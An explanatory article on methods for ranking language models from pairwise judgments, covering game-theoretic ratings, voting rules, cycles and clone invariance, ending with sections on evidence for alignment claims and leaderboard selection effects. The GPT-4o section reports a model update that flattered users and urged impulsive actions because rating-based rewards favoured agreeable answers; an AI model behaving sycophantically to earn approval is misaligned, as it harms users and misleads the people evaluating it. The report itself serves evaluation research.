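In the invented table, A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 55%, and Nash averaging rates all three equally. Suppose each pair has 100 votes, and someone then adds 30 votes per pair on prompts of a type where A beats C in 70% of votes and the other two win rates stay the same. A has now won 66 of its 130 votes against C. It therefore beats both other models and takes sole first place, while B's rating drops from 0 to −0.85, although no model has improved or declined.

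### What happens when developers chase the average

Siqi Liu, Ian Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated the effect on developers in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Each simulated model has a level of ability in each of several independent skills, and each prompt calls for a mixture of them. In every round, a developer combines random improvements until the new model takes first place. The prompts stay fixed in one version of the simulation, while in the other each round also adds the best of 64 random prompts. For the Elo leaderboard, the best prompt is the one with the widest average gap between models, which is similar to the criterion used to select Arena-Hard prompts.

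Over 32 runs, developers who maximised Elo ratings produced models increasingly specialised in the skills most common among the initial prompts. Adding prompts made the specialisation worse. When the ratings came from the three-player game described below, developers moved from one skill to another and the models stayed well rounded.

The simulated developers specialised because improving a common skill raises a model's average margin more than improving a rare one. If the prompts are on average 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% mathematics, one unit of improvement in coding raises the margin by 0.5, compared with 0.2 for mathematics. The developers cared only about rank and could improve every skill equally easily, so specialisation follows almost directly from the assumptions. Real developers have other goals, and some concentration on common skills is desirable if the prompts reflect what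 users need.

### A game with three players

The game between agents and tasks that Balduzzi and colleagues used favours the hardest tasks, including any that no program can do. Liu, Gemp and colleagues use three imaginary players instead. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. A judge then compares the two models' answers:

| Judge's verdict | King's payoff | Rebel's payoff | Prompt player's payoff |
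|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers the king's answer | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Slightly prefers the king's answer | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| Tie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers the rebel's answer | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| Strongly prefers the rebel's answer | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both chose the same model | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The prompt player gains from any prompt that separates the two models, whichever one wins, and gains nothing from a prompt that every model fails. If the rebel always copied the king's model, the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt to another, so the penalty in the last row discourages such copying.

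A model's published rating is the king's regret, which is the king's expected payoff from always choosing that model minus the king's expected payoff at the equilibrium. If the king's expected payoff is 0.20 at the equilibrium and 0.05 with a certain model, that model's rating is −0.15. As in Nash averaging, every model that the king chooses with positive probability has a rating of zero, and no model can have a rating above zero.

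### Choosing one equilibrium

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Other games can have equilibria with very different payoffs. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, each gets −12. In two of the three equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver independently swerves with probability 11/12.

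The greatest-entropy rule, which Nash averaging uses, selects the third equilibrium. But if each driver's list of options includes "straight" twice, the rule selects one of the other two, because the driver who goes straight can now split the probability between two identical options. The ratings change even though the drivers have no new options.

The game with real language models had at least 80 equilibria in which no player randomises. They arise when one model wins a prompt as decisively as possible against every other model. The king and the prompt player cannot gain by changing their choices, and the rebel loses whichever model it picks. Liu, Gemp and colleagues found five such prompts, each with 16 possible rebels. A leaderboard based on one of these equilibria would depend on a single prompt and a single opponent.

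To select an equilibrium, the method starts with players who almost ignore their payoffs and stay close to a set of default probabilities. It then makes the players gradually more responsive to their payoffs and follows the equilibrium as it moves. The equilibrium it reaches depends on the defaults, which duplicate options can distort. If a player has two distinct options, X and Y, but Y is listed three times, equal default probabilities for the four entries give Y a total of 75%.

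Affinity entropy, the paper's main technical contribution, corrects the defaults by taking account of how similar the options are:

*H* = (1/*p*) [1 − Σᵢ (Σⱼ *U*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)^(*p*+1)]

Here *x*ⱼ is the probability of option *j*, *U* is a rescaled table of similarities between options, and *p* is a setting between 0 and 1. With *p* = 1, the value used in the experiments, and only exact copies counted as similar, the formula becomes much simpler:

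*H* = 1 − the sum, over distinct options, of (total probability of all copies)²

With 25% on X and 75% on Y, this is 1 − 0.0625 − 0.5625 = 0.375. Its maximum is 0.5, reached when X and Y each have half the probability, no matter how Y's half is divided among its copies. So the starting point is the same with or without copies.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues also compared their chosen equilibrium with 127 others in which players randomise. Theirs was the least risky, meaning that players who followed it lost the least when other players followed different equilibria. This supports their choice, but the 127 were not a representative sample, because the team had searched for equilibria whose ratings differed as much as possible.

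### The test on Arena-Hard

The experiment used 17 models and the 500 prompts in the original version of Arena-Hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models on every prompt eight times, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 judgments. The equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with Gemini 1.5 Pro first in both and a few models moving one or two places.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. Its Elo rank dropped sharply after 250 copies, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500. When they selected the equilibrium with ordinary entropy instead of affinity entropy, the copies did change the ranking.

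People who repeat a request usually reword it, so near-copies matter more in practice than exact ones. To simulate near-copies, the researchers changed the copied prompts' payoffs by random amounts of up to 0.01. The equilibrium ranking then changed only gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts. But 0.01 is very little noise for a judge's verdicts. The similarity setting was also strict enough to treat two prompts as entirely different if their payoffs typically differ by 0.01, so reworded prompts would probably count as new ones.

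The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also ranked itself first. Liu, Gemp and colleagues warn that it may prefer its own answers and that their ranking is not an objective assessment of the models. Protection against copies would not correct such a bias, because the equilibrium is calculated from the judge's verdicts. The equilibrium may even increase the effect of the judge's errors. A small set of prompts that separated the strongest models had most of the influence on the ratings, and some of those prompts may have seemed to separate the models well only because the judge made mistakes on them.

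A second version of the rating let the players coordinate their choices. It gave a three-way tie between Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, each of which gained most from comparisons with models in its own family. Liu, Gemp and colleagues suggest this is because developers choose to release models that compare well with their own earlier or smaller ones. Another possible reason is that the better of two related models wins by more than its score implies, a pattern Bakshi and colleagues found in Arena's votes.

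### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues developed deviation ratings, which do not require anyone to select an equilibrium. The ratings are based on the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a single random draw picks the prompt and both models. Before the draw, each player can agree to follow it or commit to one fixed choice. The draw is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by committing. A model's rating is the expected gain from committing to it, which is zero or negative.

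As in the two-player case, the calculation repeatedly makes the highest remaining rating as low as possible and then fixes it, but it now covers the choices of all three players. The ratings are unique because the smallest achievable gain is a single number, even though several draws may achieve it. They are also clone-invariant because copying a model or prompt duplicates an existing constraint and creates more ways to divide the probability, but doesn't change the achievable gains.

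For example, suppose the win rates in the invented table come from different kinds of prompt, and all voters agree on the ranking for each kind. They rank the models A, B, C on 30% of prompts, B, C, A on another 30%, C, A, B on 25%, and A, C, B on the remaining 15%. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The best draw picks prompts so that A, B and C are each best a third of the time, and gives both players the best model for the prompt. A player who committed to A would tie a third of the time and lose the rest, so A's rating is −2/3. B and C have the same rating, so all three models tie.

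That calculation did not use the percentages. Suppose instead that the models rank A, B, C on 99 of 100 prompts and C, A, B on the other one. The ratings are then −1/2 for A and C and −1 for B. C ties for first place even though it comes last on 99% of the prompts, because those 99 prompts have identical results and a clone-invariant method must treat them as one.

The main objection to removing redundancy automatically is that an operator cannot tell from the results alone whether prompts are repeated because someone is trying to manipulate the leaderboard or because many people need the same thing. Marris and colleagues argue that clone invariance lets an operator include all available data without curating it. But a developer who can no longer gain by repeating a favourable prompt might still gain by finding one unusual prompt on which its model beats all the others.

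Marris and colleagues used public LiveBench scores from August 2024. They could not use Arena's votes, because each prompt there has answers from only two models. Each model player's payoff was the difference between the two models' scores on the chosen task, and the task player's payoff was the absolute value of that difference. Breaking the ratings down by task helps explain the four-way tie for first place. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out in code generation and Gemini 1.5 Pro in summarising. Someone choosing a model may find this breakdown more useful than the tie.

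In another experiment, Marris and colleagues started with eight random strategies for a game, then repeatedly rated them, discarded the worst quarter and replaced those with new random ones. In a version of poker, both deviation ratings and plain averages moved the group closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In a negotiation game, where players can also gain together, only deviation ratings did.

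### Ratings from simulated evolution

An earlier method, *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019), avoids choosing between equilibria by simulating evolution in a population whose members all use the same strategy. Occasionally one member tries another strategy, which either spreads through the whole population or dies out. Strategies with higher payoffs are more likely to spread, and the setting α controls how much more likely. A strategy's rating is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

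With a high α, a population playing the invented table would cycle from A to C to B and back to A, spending a third of its time on each. Marris and colleagues point out that the method is not clone-invariant. If C had an exact copy, two strategies could replace A, so a population using A would switch twice as fast. A's share would fall to 20%, and C and its copy would have 20% each. B would rank first with 40% because the model it beats appears twice.

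Omidshafiei and colleagues emphasise that the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of strategy profiles (combinations of one strategy per player). Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *α^α-Rank*, object that the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. That growth matters less for language models, where three players are enough. 500 prompts and 17 models give 144,500 profiles, far fewer than the roughly 33 million that the faster version by Yang and colleagues handled.

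### A separate equilibrium for each prompt

All these methods produce one rating per model, but someone with a particular task needs to know which model is best for that task. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) introduces NashEval, which predicts a separate equilibrium mixture of models for each prompt.

It first estimates how every pair of models would compare on a prompt, including pairs that no judge has compared on it. A plain prediction can be biased, so NashEval adds a correction wherever there is a real verdict:

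corrected value = prediction + (verdict − prediction) / probability of comparing that pair

In the main experiment, judges saw 20 of the 45 possible pairs for each training prompt, so each error was multiplied by 2.25 to compensate for the missing comparisons. A second model then learns to predict the equilibrium from the prompt. A small penalty on uneven mixtures keeps the equilibrium from changing sharply when the estimates change slightly, but clone invariance no longer holds exactly.

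Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, a collection of benchmark results. If two models had different scores on a prompt, the one with the higher score won. If both failed, they tied, and if both succeeded, a machine judge chose between them. The three judges had different priorities (rigour, depth and efficiency), so their combined preferences could form cycles.

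The researchers held back 500 prompts and had all three judges assess every pair on them. They measured exploitability, the average lead (wins minus losses) of an opponent who always picks the best reply to the method's mixture. Exploitability is zero at an exact equilibrium.

| Method | Adapts to the prompt | Exploitability | Lead over NashEval head to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| NashEval | Yes | 0.380 | – |
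| NashEval without the correction | Yes | 0.398 | −0.016 |
| Bradley-Terry with a correction | Yes | 0.395 | −0.010 |
| Bradley-Terry without a correction | Yes | 0.401 | 0.014 |
| One equilibrium for all prompts | No | 0.423 | −0.030 |
| Pluralistic leaderboard | No | 0.470 | −0.136 |

NashEval had the lowest exploitability, 0.380, but an opponent who knew the verdicts would still win 38 percentage points more often than it lost. Adapting to the prompt reduced exploitability more than allowing for cycles did. Moving from one equilibrium for all prompts to the corrected Bradley-Terry method reduced it by 0.028, and moving from there to NashEval reduced it by a further 0.015. Ma and colleagues write that the head-to-head results favour NashEval over every competitor, but in their figures the uncorrected Bradley-Terry method is slightly ahead of it.

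NashEval's advantage was larger where cycles were more common. In a driving simulator, three judges with different views on speed and safety produced cycles in about a third of the traffic settings. NashEval's exploitability there was 0.066, compared with 0.099 for the corrected Bradley-Terry method. On simulated data with a single voter, and so no cycles, Bradley-Terry did about as well as NashEval.

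Ma and colleagues also applied the method to 17,480 Arena votes on 15 models. NashEval put all the weight on DeepSeek R1 for English coding prompts without mathematics or detailed instructions, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ordinary English prompts. The researchers treat these results as descriptive, since nobody knows the true equilibria. They also calculated equilibria directly from each group's votes, but these are a weak check because a group needed only 100 votes to be included and there are 105 pairs of models. A group that small averages less than one vote per pair, so chance alone could produce very different equilibria.

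### Choices, costs and checking

None of these methods removes the need for judgment. The operator still has to choose the payoffs, the prompts and usually a judge:

| | Main choices | Data and computing | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player Nash ratings | Payoffs, similarity setting, prompts, judge | Every pair on every prompt; ordinary hardware can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts | Most of the answers are public, but the judging would have to be repeated |
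| Deviation ratings | Payoffs, tasks or prompts | Every model on every task; the experiments ran on a consumer processor | Use the public LiveBench scores and a free solver |
| α-Rank | Payoffs, value of α | A payoff for every combination of choices | Run the free implementation in *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games |
| NashEval | Description of each prompt, judges, strength of the smoothing penalty | Some pairs on each prompt, plus training several prediction models | Benchmark scores are public, but judges' verdicts and trained models also affect the result |

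Once NashEval is trained, it rates models on a new prompt quickly. Ma and colleagues report that its running time stayed steady as they added models, while the running time of a conventional solver, which tried every possible subset of models, grew exponentially. Linear programming can find an unsmoothed equilibrium much faster than that solver, so the comparison exaggerates NashEval's advantage.

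Collecting judgments usually takes more resources than solving the game. With eight judgments per pair on each of 500 prompts, a full table for the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard would require about 364 million judgments. Ratings based on task scores would need only 7,686 scores for 427 models on LiveBench's 18 tasks. However, on any one task, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C always equals A's lead over C, so this approach cannot detect a cycle within a task.

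Arena and AlpacaEval use none of these methods for their main rankings.

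## Ranking models with voting rules

Voting rules need only an order of the models, whereas equilibrium ratings depend on how much each win is worth. A voting rule treats each prompt, task or judge as a voter and combines their rankings without assuming that any model has a score. An operator can therefore combine tasks measured in different units, and can give a task more weight by counting its vote several times.

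In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot and colleagues applied voting rules to results from HELM, Stanford University's collection of language-model tests. When all votes had equal weight, most rules ranked text-davinci-002 first. When the toxicity vote counted five times and the bias and fairness votes three times each, seven of nine rules ranked YaLM first.

A cycle is possible only if the voters do more than mark answers right or wrong. If each model answers each question once, A's lead over B in head-to-head wins is the difference between their numbers of right answers. A's lead over C is then the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, which rules out a cycle. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that in this case voting rules such as Copeland's reproduce the order by accuracy, apart from ties.

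### What each rule does with a cycle

If one model beats every other head to head (a Condorcet winner), the first four rules below always put it first. Bradley-Terry does not, and neither does Borda's rule, which gives a model one point for every model below it on each ballot. The invented table, in which A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 55%, has no Condorcet winner:

| Rule | Method | Result |
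|---|---|---|
| Copeland | One point for each model beaten, half a point for each draw | Three-way tie |
| Ranked pairs | Accept head-to-head results from the largest lead to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | A, B, C |
| Kemeny | Choose the order that agrees with the most votes | A, B, C |
| Maximal lottery | Choose a random mixture that no other mixture beats on average | A 0.29, B 0.14, C 0.57 |
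| Bradley-Terry or Borda, equal votes per pair | Rank by average win rate | A, C, B |

With 100 votes per pair, A leads B by 40 votes, B leads C by 20 and C leads A by 10. Ranked pairs keeps the first two results and discards the third, giving the order A, B, C. Kemeny's rule chooses the order that agrees with the most votes, which is also A, B, C, with 70 + 60 + 45 = 175 of the 300 votes. The order C, A, B agrees with 165, and the Bradley-Terry order, A, C, B, agrees with 155.

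When three models form a cycle, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule both discard the narrowest result, so a small change in one win rate can reorder all three. If B's win rate against C fell to 54%, that result would become the narrowest, and C would move from last place to first, making the order C, A, B. With 100 votes per pair, sampling noise alone would cause this about one time in five.

In a maximal lottery, as in Nash averaging, each model's probability is proportional to the winner's lead in the pairing of the other two models. The leads of 20, 10 and 40 votes give probabilities of 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57. If the lottery uses only which model won each pairing, every lead counts as 1 and each model has a probability of one third.

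Leads should be measured by win rate rather than vote count, so that their size does not depend on how often the site showed each pair. With vote counts, if A and C met 1,000 times and the other pairs 100 times each, C would lead A by 100 votes, and ranked pairs would put C first. Like Bradley-Terry, however, all these rules can overlook the minorities that the pluralistic ranking of Haghtalab and colleagues protects.

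### Nine rules on the same results

Lanctot and colleagues compared five rules that respect a Condorcet winner with four that need not. The first group was Copeland, ranked pairs, Kemeny, maximal lotteries and Schulze's rule, which compares chains of head-to-head wins by their weakest link. The second was Borda, approval (places near the top), plurality (first places only) and the single transferable vote, or STV, which eliminates weak candidates and passes on their votes. The table shows which competitor came first:

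| Results | Five Condorcet rules | Borda | Approval | Plurality and STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 programs, 54 Atari games | Rainbow | Rainbow | Rainbow | Rainbow |
| The same, plus a human and a random player | Rainbow | Rainbow | Rainbow | Human |
| 25 language models, 8 AgentBench tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| HELM core tests, one vote per type of metric | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | text-ada-001 |
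| HELM, one vote for each of 39 tests | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 |
| 7 prompts, 5 summarising tasks | Prompt 6 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 6 | Prompt 2 |

The choice of voting rule mattered little when one competitor was clearly ahead. The human player came first in 19 Atari games, more than any program did, but ranked seventh of ten under all five Condorcet rules.

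The disagreement over code-davinci-002 is harder to interpret. It beat every other model head to head but did not make Borda's top ten. Some models had no results on some tests, and Borda gives a model no points on a test where it has no result, which probably explains the low ranking. Head-to-head rules avoid that penalty, but they may compare different pairs of models on different tests.

Lanctot and colleagues also applied head-to-head rules to 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models. GPT-4 came first under every rule. Lower in the rankings, the maximal lottery showed the cycle among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy that Gharat and colleagues later reported. RWKV led chatglm by 20 votes, but chatglm's lead over gpt4all and gpt4all's lead over RWKV were only two votes each, too small to be evidence that the cycle is real.

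The lottery still gave gpt4all a probability of 83%. This matters because Lanctot and colleagues use lotteries to build a full ranking. They put every model with positive probability in the top tier, rank the models in that tier by probability, then remove them and repeat the process for the next tier. In the invented table, this gives C, A, B, a third order from the same votes. The tiers are informative, but the order within a tier reflects how the other models did against each other.

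### How maximal lotteries differ from Nash averaging

Maximal lotteries and Nash averaging solve the same kind of game with different payoffs. A maximal lottery counts how many voters prefer one model to another, while Nash averaging also uses the size of each difference. If one model wins a single task by 10 points and loses seven tasks by 1 point each, Nash averaging favours it and a maximal lottery favours its opponent. On a leaderboard of pairwise votes, the two methods give nearly the same result. In the invented table, C's weight is 0.57 with vote leads and 0.58 with log-odds.

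Another difference is that Nash averaging uses the mixture to rate the models, whereas the lottery outputs the mixture itself. Nash averaging also sets its own task weights, while a lottery uses the operator's. Of the five summarising tasks, Nash averaging used only two, and it ranked prompt 6, the Condorcet winner, last.

Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries because they combine two properties that no deterministic rule can have together. They always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, and if two separate sets of voters choose the same winner, the combined set chooses it too. When there is a cycle, however, the winner depends partly on chance. That is acceptable for routing users' requests among several models, but less useful for finding out which model is better.

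### Approximating Kemeny's order

Finding Kemeny's order can take too long when there are many models. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it by giving each model a rating θ. A vote for *a* over *b* then costs

1 / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ))

The penalty is near 0 if *a* is rated well above *b* and near 1 if it is rated well below. τ controls how sharply the penalty changes between the two. When the ratings are far apart, the total penalty is almost exactly the number of votes that contradict the ranking, which Kemeny's rule minimises. Bradley-Terry's penalty for such a vote has no upper limit, so a surprising result can shift its scores much more.

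When the total loss is as low as possible, a Condorcet winner always has the highest allowed rating. More voters prefer it to each rival than prefer that rival to it, so raising its rating reduces the loss from its comparisons with every rival. Suppose two voters rank three models A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, but A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six, so Elo puts A first. The new method ranks them C, A, B.

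The guarantee holds only if the calculation finds the global minimum, and gradient descent can stop at a local one. The team tested the method on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of elections, sports results and other preferences. When a Condorcet winner existed, the method ranked it first 92% to 100% of the time in groups of up to 500 candidates, but 56% of the time in larger groups. For the 865 sets with ten candidates or fewer, where the exact Kemeny order was available, the method's order differed from it on at most 4.3% of pairs on average.

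The team also tested how well the rankings predicted new games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, using 31,049 games among 52,958 people. An earlier test by some of the same researchers had found that Copeland's rule predicted results better than Elo. In the new test, the two tied, each misordering an average of 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players per game. Soft Condorcet Optimization reduced this to 8.10, and a variant with a convex loss reduced it to 8.05. These gains are slightly overstated because they were measured at the point in training when error on the test games was lowest. The variant lacks the guarantee about Condorcet winners, so that guarantee does not explain its better predictions.

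*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the approximation to rank 16 candidates, with each game as a voter, on the grounds that an exact search would cover 16! orders, about 21 trillion. But dynamic programming finds the exact ranking of 16 candidates in under a second by reusing the best orders of smaller sets. The approximation becomes useful with several dozen models or more.

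### An exact order when one disc is enough

In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) solve a weighted version of Kemeny's problem exactly for one kind of table. They look for the order that maximizes the summed log-odds of each higher-placed model beating each lower-placed one. Contradicting a 90% win rate therefore lowers this sum more than contradicting a 51% one. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

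Their shortcut works when a single disc, the two-number model that Bertrand and colleagues proposed, reproduces all the log-odds. Such a table can contain cycles. The method has four steps:

1. Draw each model's two numbers as an arrow from the origin.
2. Add one more arrow, chosen so that all the arrows sum to zero.
3. Sort the arrows anticlockwise by direction.
4. Read off the models, starting just after the added arrow.

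Placing the arrows end to end in a given order forms a closed polygon whose signed area is half the total log-odds for that order. Sorting the arrows by direction gives a convex polygon, which has the largest possible area.

One disc can reproduce any three-model table, so the method is exact for the invented table. The arrows (0, 1) for A, (−0.85, 0) for B and (0.20, −0.48) for C reproduce its log-odds, and the added arrow is (0.65, −0.52). Sorting gives the ranking A, B, C, with a total of 1.05. The next-best ranking is C, A, B, with a total of 0.64.

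For 18 items whose arrows were already known, sorting took 52 microseconds and dynamic programming took 0.44 seconds. But the method needs a result for every pair, and real tables fit one disc only approximately.

### Cycles from five questions

Liu and colleagues tested the method on real judgments, using ten judges' scores for 63 language models on Arena-Hard. They sorted the models by strength into nine groups of seven and split 200 questions into blocks of five. Each combination of group, judge and block gave one results table, and 34.7% of the 3,600 tables contained a cycle. The share was 29.5% in the strongest group and 22.3% in the weakest, and it peaked at 40.8% in a group between them.

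The judges scored each answer separately, so the scores on any single question rank the models consistently. Every cycle therefore comes from pooling questions, as in the Condorcet paradox. Five questions is also a very small sample, and a model that would do better than another on 60% of questions would still lose on most of the five about 32% of the time.

Random rankings show how often cycles arise from noise alone. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, gives a 70.4% probability of a Condorcet winner when five voters rank seven equally good candidates. Nearly 30% of such tables therefore have a cycle at the top, and others have a cycle only lower down. In simulations for *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023), random rankings from three voters produced a cycle somewhere in 32.6% of elections with five candidates and 48.9% with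 six. With five voters and seven candidates, well over half of elections should contain a cycle.

Small samples could therefore explain all of the 34.7%. The observed share is lower than pure noise would produce, presumably because the models in each group differ somewhat in strength. The peak in the middle resembles the spinning-top pattern that Czarnecki and colleagues described, but larger gaps in strength within the top and bottom groups would produce the same peak. Pooling all 200 questions before counting cycles would be a better test, because a model with a 60% chance of winning each question would then lose the majority less than 1% of the time.

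In the tables with cycles, the new method's shortfall from the best possible total was 44% smaller than Borda's. Over all 3,600 tables, Copeland's rule did slightly better than the new method. Both comparisons have the same problem, because they measure fit to the five questions used to produce the ranking. Neither shows which method comes closer to the models' true order.

### What voting rules cost

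Copeland's rule treats a 51% win rate the same as a 90% one. This discards useful information and makes the result sensitive to noise. With 100 votes, a model whose true win rate is 51% loses the majority vote 38% of the time.

Voting rules also have trouble when some pairs of models have never been compared. In simulated four-player games, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues found that maximal lotteries, Borda and approval produced the rankings furthest from the true order. Soft Condorcet Optimization was closest when at least 59% of pairs of players had never met. The ranked pairs method did about as well when players faced opponents of similar skill.

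Computing time is a serious problem only for Kemeny's rule. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule take a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of models, about 78 million for the 427 on Arena's text leaderboard. Finding Kemeny's order by dynamic programming takes more than twice as long with each added model. At the speed measured for 18 items, 40 models would take about seven weeks. The extra computation may be worthwhile for small sets of models. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), where language models judged one another's answers, Kemeny's rule agreed with human rankings better than the other ways of combining the judgments.

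Copies of a model can also change the result. With one copy of C added to the invented table, Copeland's rule ranks B first with two points, followed by C and its copy with one and a half each, and A with one. Changing the result under Kemeny's rule takes more copies, but with five entries of C in total, B moves into first place and A drops to last. Ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and maximal lotteries protect the winner against exact copies.

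Adding a genuinely new model can disrupt a ranking just as much. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on HELM's high-school world history questions by their average rank across accuracy, speed and output length. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 existing models, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects. Comparing models by a simple majority of metrics can also fail, because it can produce cycles. A search across different sets of three metrics found cycles in 51 subjects, though they are easy to find with only three voters and up to 23 models.

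Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem shows that no rule avoids all these problems. With at least three models and two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet three conditions: if every voter puts A above B, so does the result; the order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two; and no single voter's ranking always decides the result. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs break the second condition. Both put A above C in the invented table, but if the operator removed B, C would rank above A. The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone and must handle every possible set of them, so it doesn't show that any particular benchmark lacks a sound order. For example, majority voting among an odd number of metrics cannot produce a cycle if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and, on each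 side of that model, ranks the others lower the further away they are. Gordienko and colleagues found that all 57 subjects met this condition in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested.

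## Reporting that a new model is better aligned than an old one

Developers use a higher leaderboard score to support three different claims about a new model: that people prefer its answers, that it beats its predecessor, and that it is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as it should, for instance by telling the truth and refusing harmful requests. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
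|---|---|
| People prefer the new model's answers | Votes from the relevant users, on the relevant prompts, against named opponents |
| The new model beats its predecessor | Direct votes between the two exact versions |
| The new model is better aligned | Tests of specific conduct on both versions, with pass criteria chosen in advance |

Suppose B in the invented table is a developer's old model and C is its replacement. With equal votes per pair, Bradley-Terry puts C 12 Elo points above B. The developer could truthfully announce that the new model ranks higher, although voters who compare the two directly prefer the old one 60% of the time. The three win rates also don't show whether either model is honest.

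### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Test users liked the new version, but it behaved worse than the previous one, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

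Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results of this test and most of the company's automatic tests were positive. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

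The A/B test was a poor check partly because it relied on the same kind of signal as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whatever else has changed. OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment. It published no win rates, so the size of the users' preference is unknown.

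Cycles did not cause this failure, because the test compared only a new version with an old one, and a cycle needs at least three models. Even a perfect rating method would have confirmed that users liked the update. OpenAI lacked a measure of sycophancy, which is explicitly discouraged by its own Model Spec, the document setting out how its models should act. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

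### Llama 4 and private testing

A leaderboard score can also come from a different model than the one people receive. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, added the downloadable version, and updated its policies.

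*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested many other variants first. The study combined several sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Because Arena removes private models from the data it publishes, the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company.

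*The Leaderboard Illusion* used this method to count 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images. It found none from academic labs. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

The counts are approximate, since a model can misidentify its maker. Meta was also preparing Llama 4 during those three months, so its total may be unusually high. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete in Arena with those of the companies the team audited.

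### How picking the best variant raises a score

A measured score is the true score plus an error that comes from the limited number of votes. A developer who tests several variants and publishes the highest score will usually pick one whose error was favourable. Suppose five identical variants each have a true score of 1,500, and their measured scores are 1,489, 1,496, 1,500, 1,502 and 1,513. The developer publishes 1,513, which is 13 points too high, even though the five scores average 1,500.

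Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. The next table gives the expected gain when each variant receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, so that each score has a standard error of about 11 Elo points. The last two columns assume that the variants' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain from luck | Different variants: real gain | Different variants: gain from luck |
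|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 | 17 | 19 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 24 | 13 |

Arena's top fifteen models were recently within 34 points of each other, so gaining 22 points by luck could move a model up many places. Those points disappear when new voters judge the chosen variant. The real gain remains, but it is a gain in appeal to Arena's voters. If the variants differ in how much they flatter users, choosing by votes may select the most flattering one.

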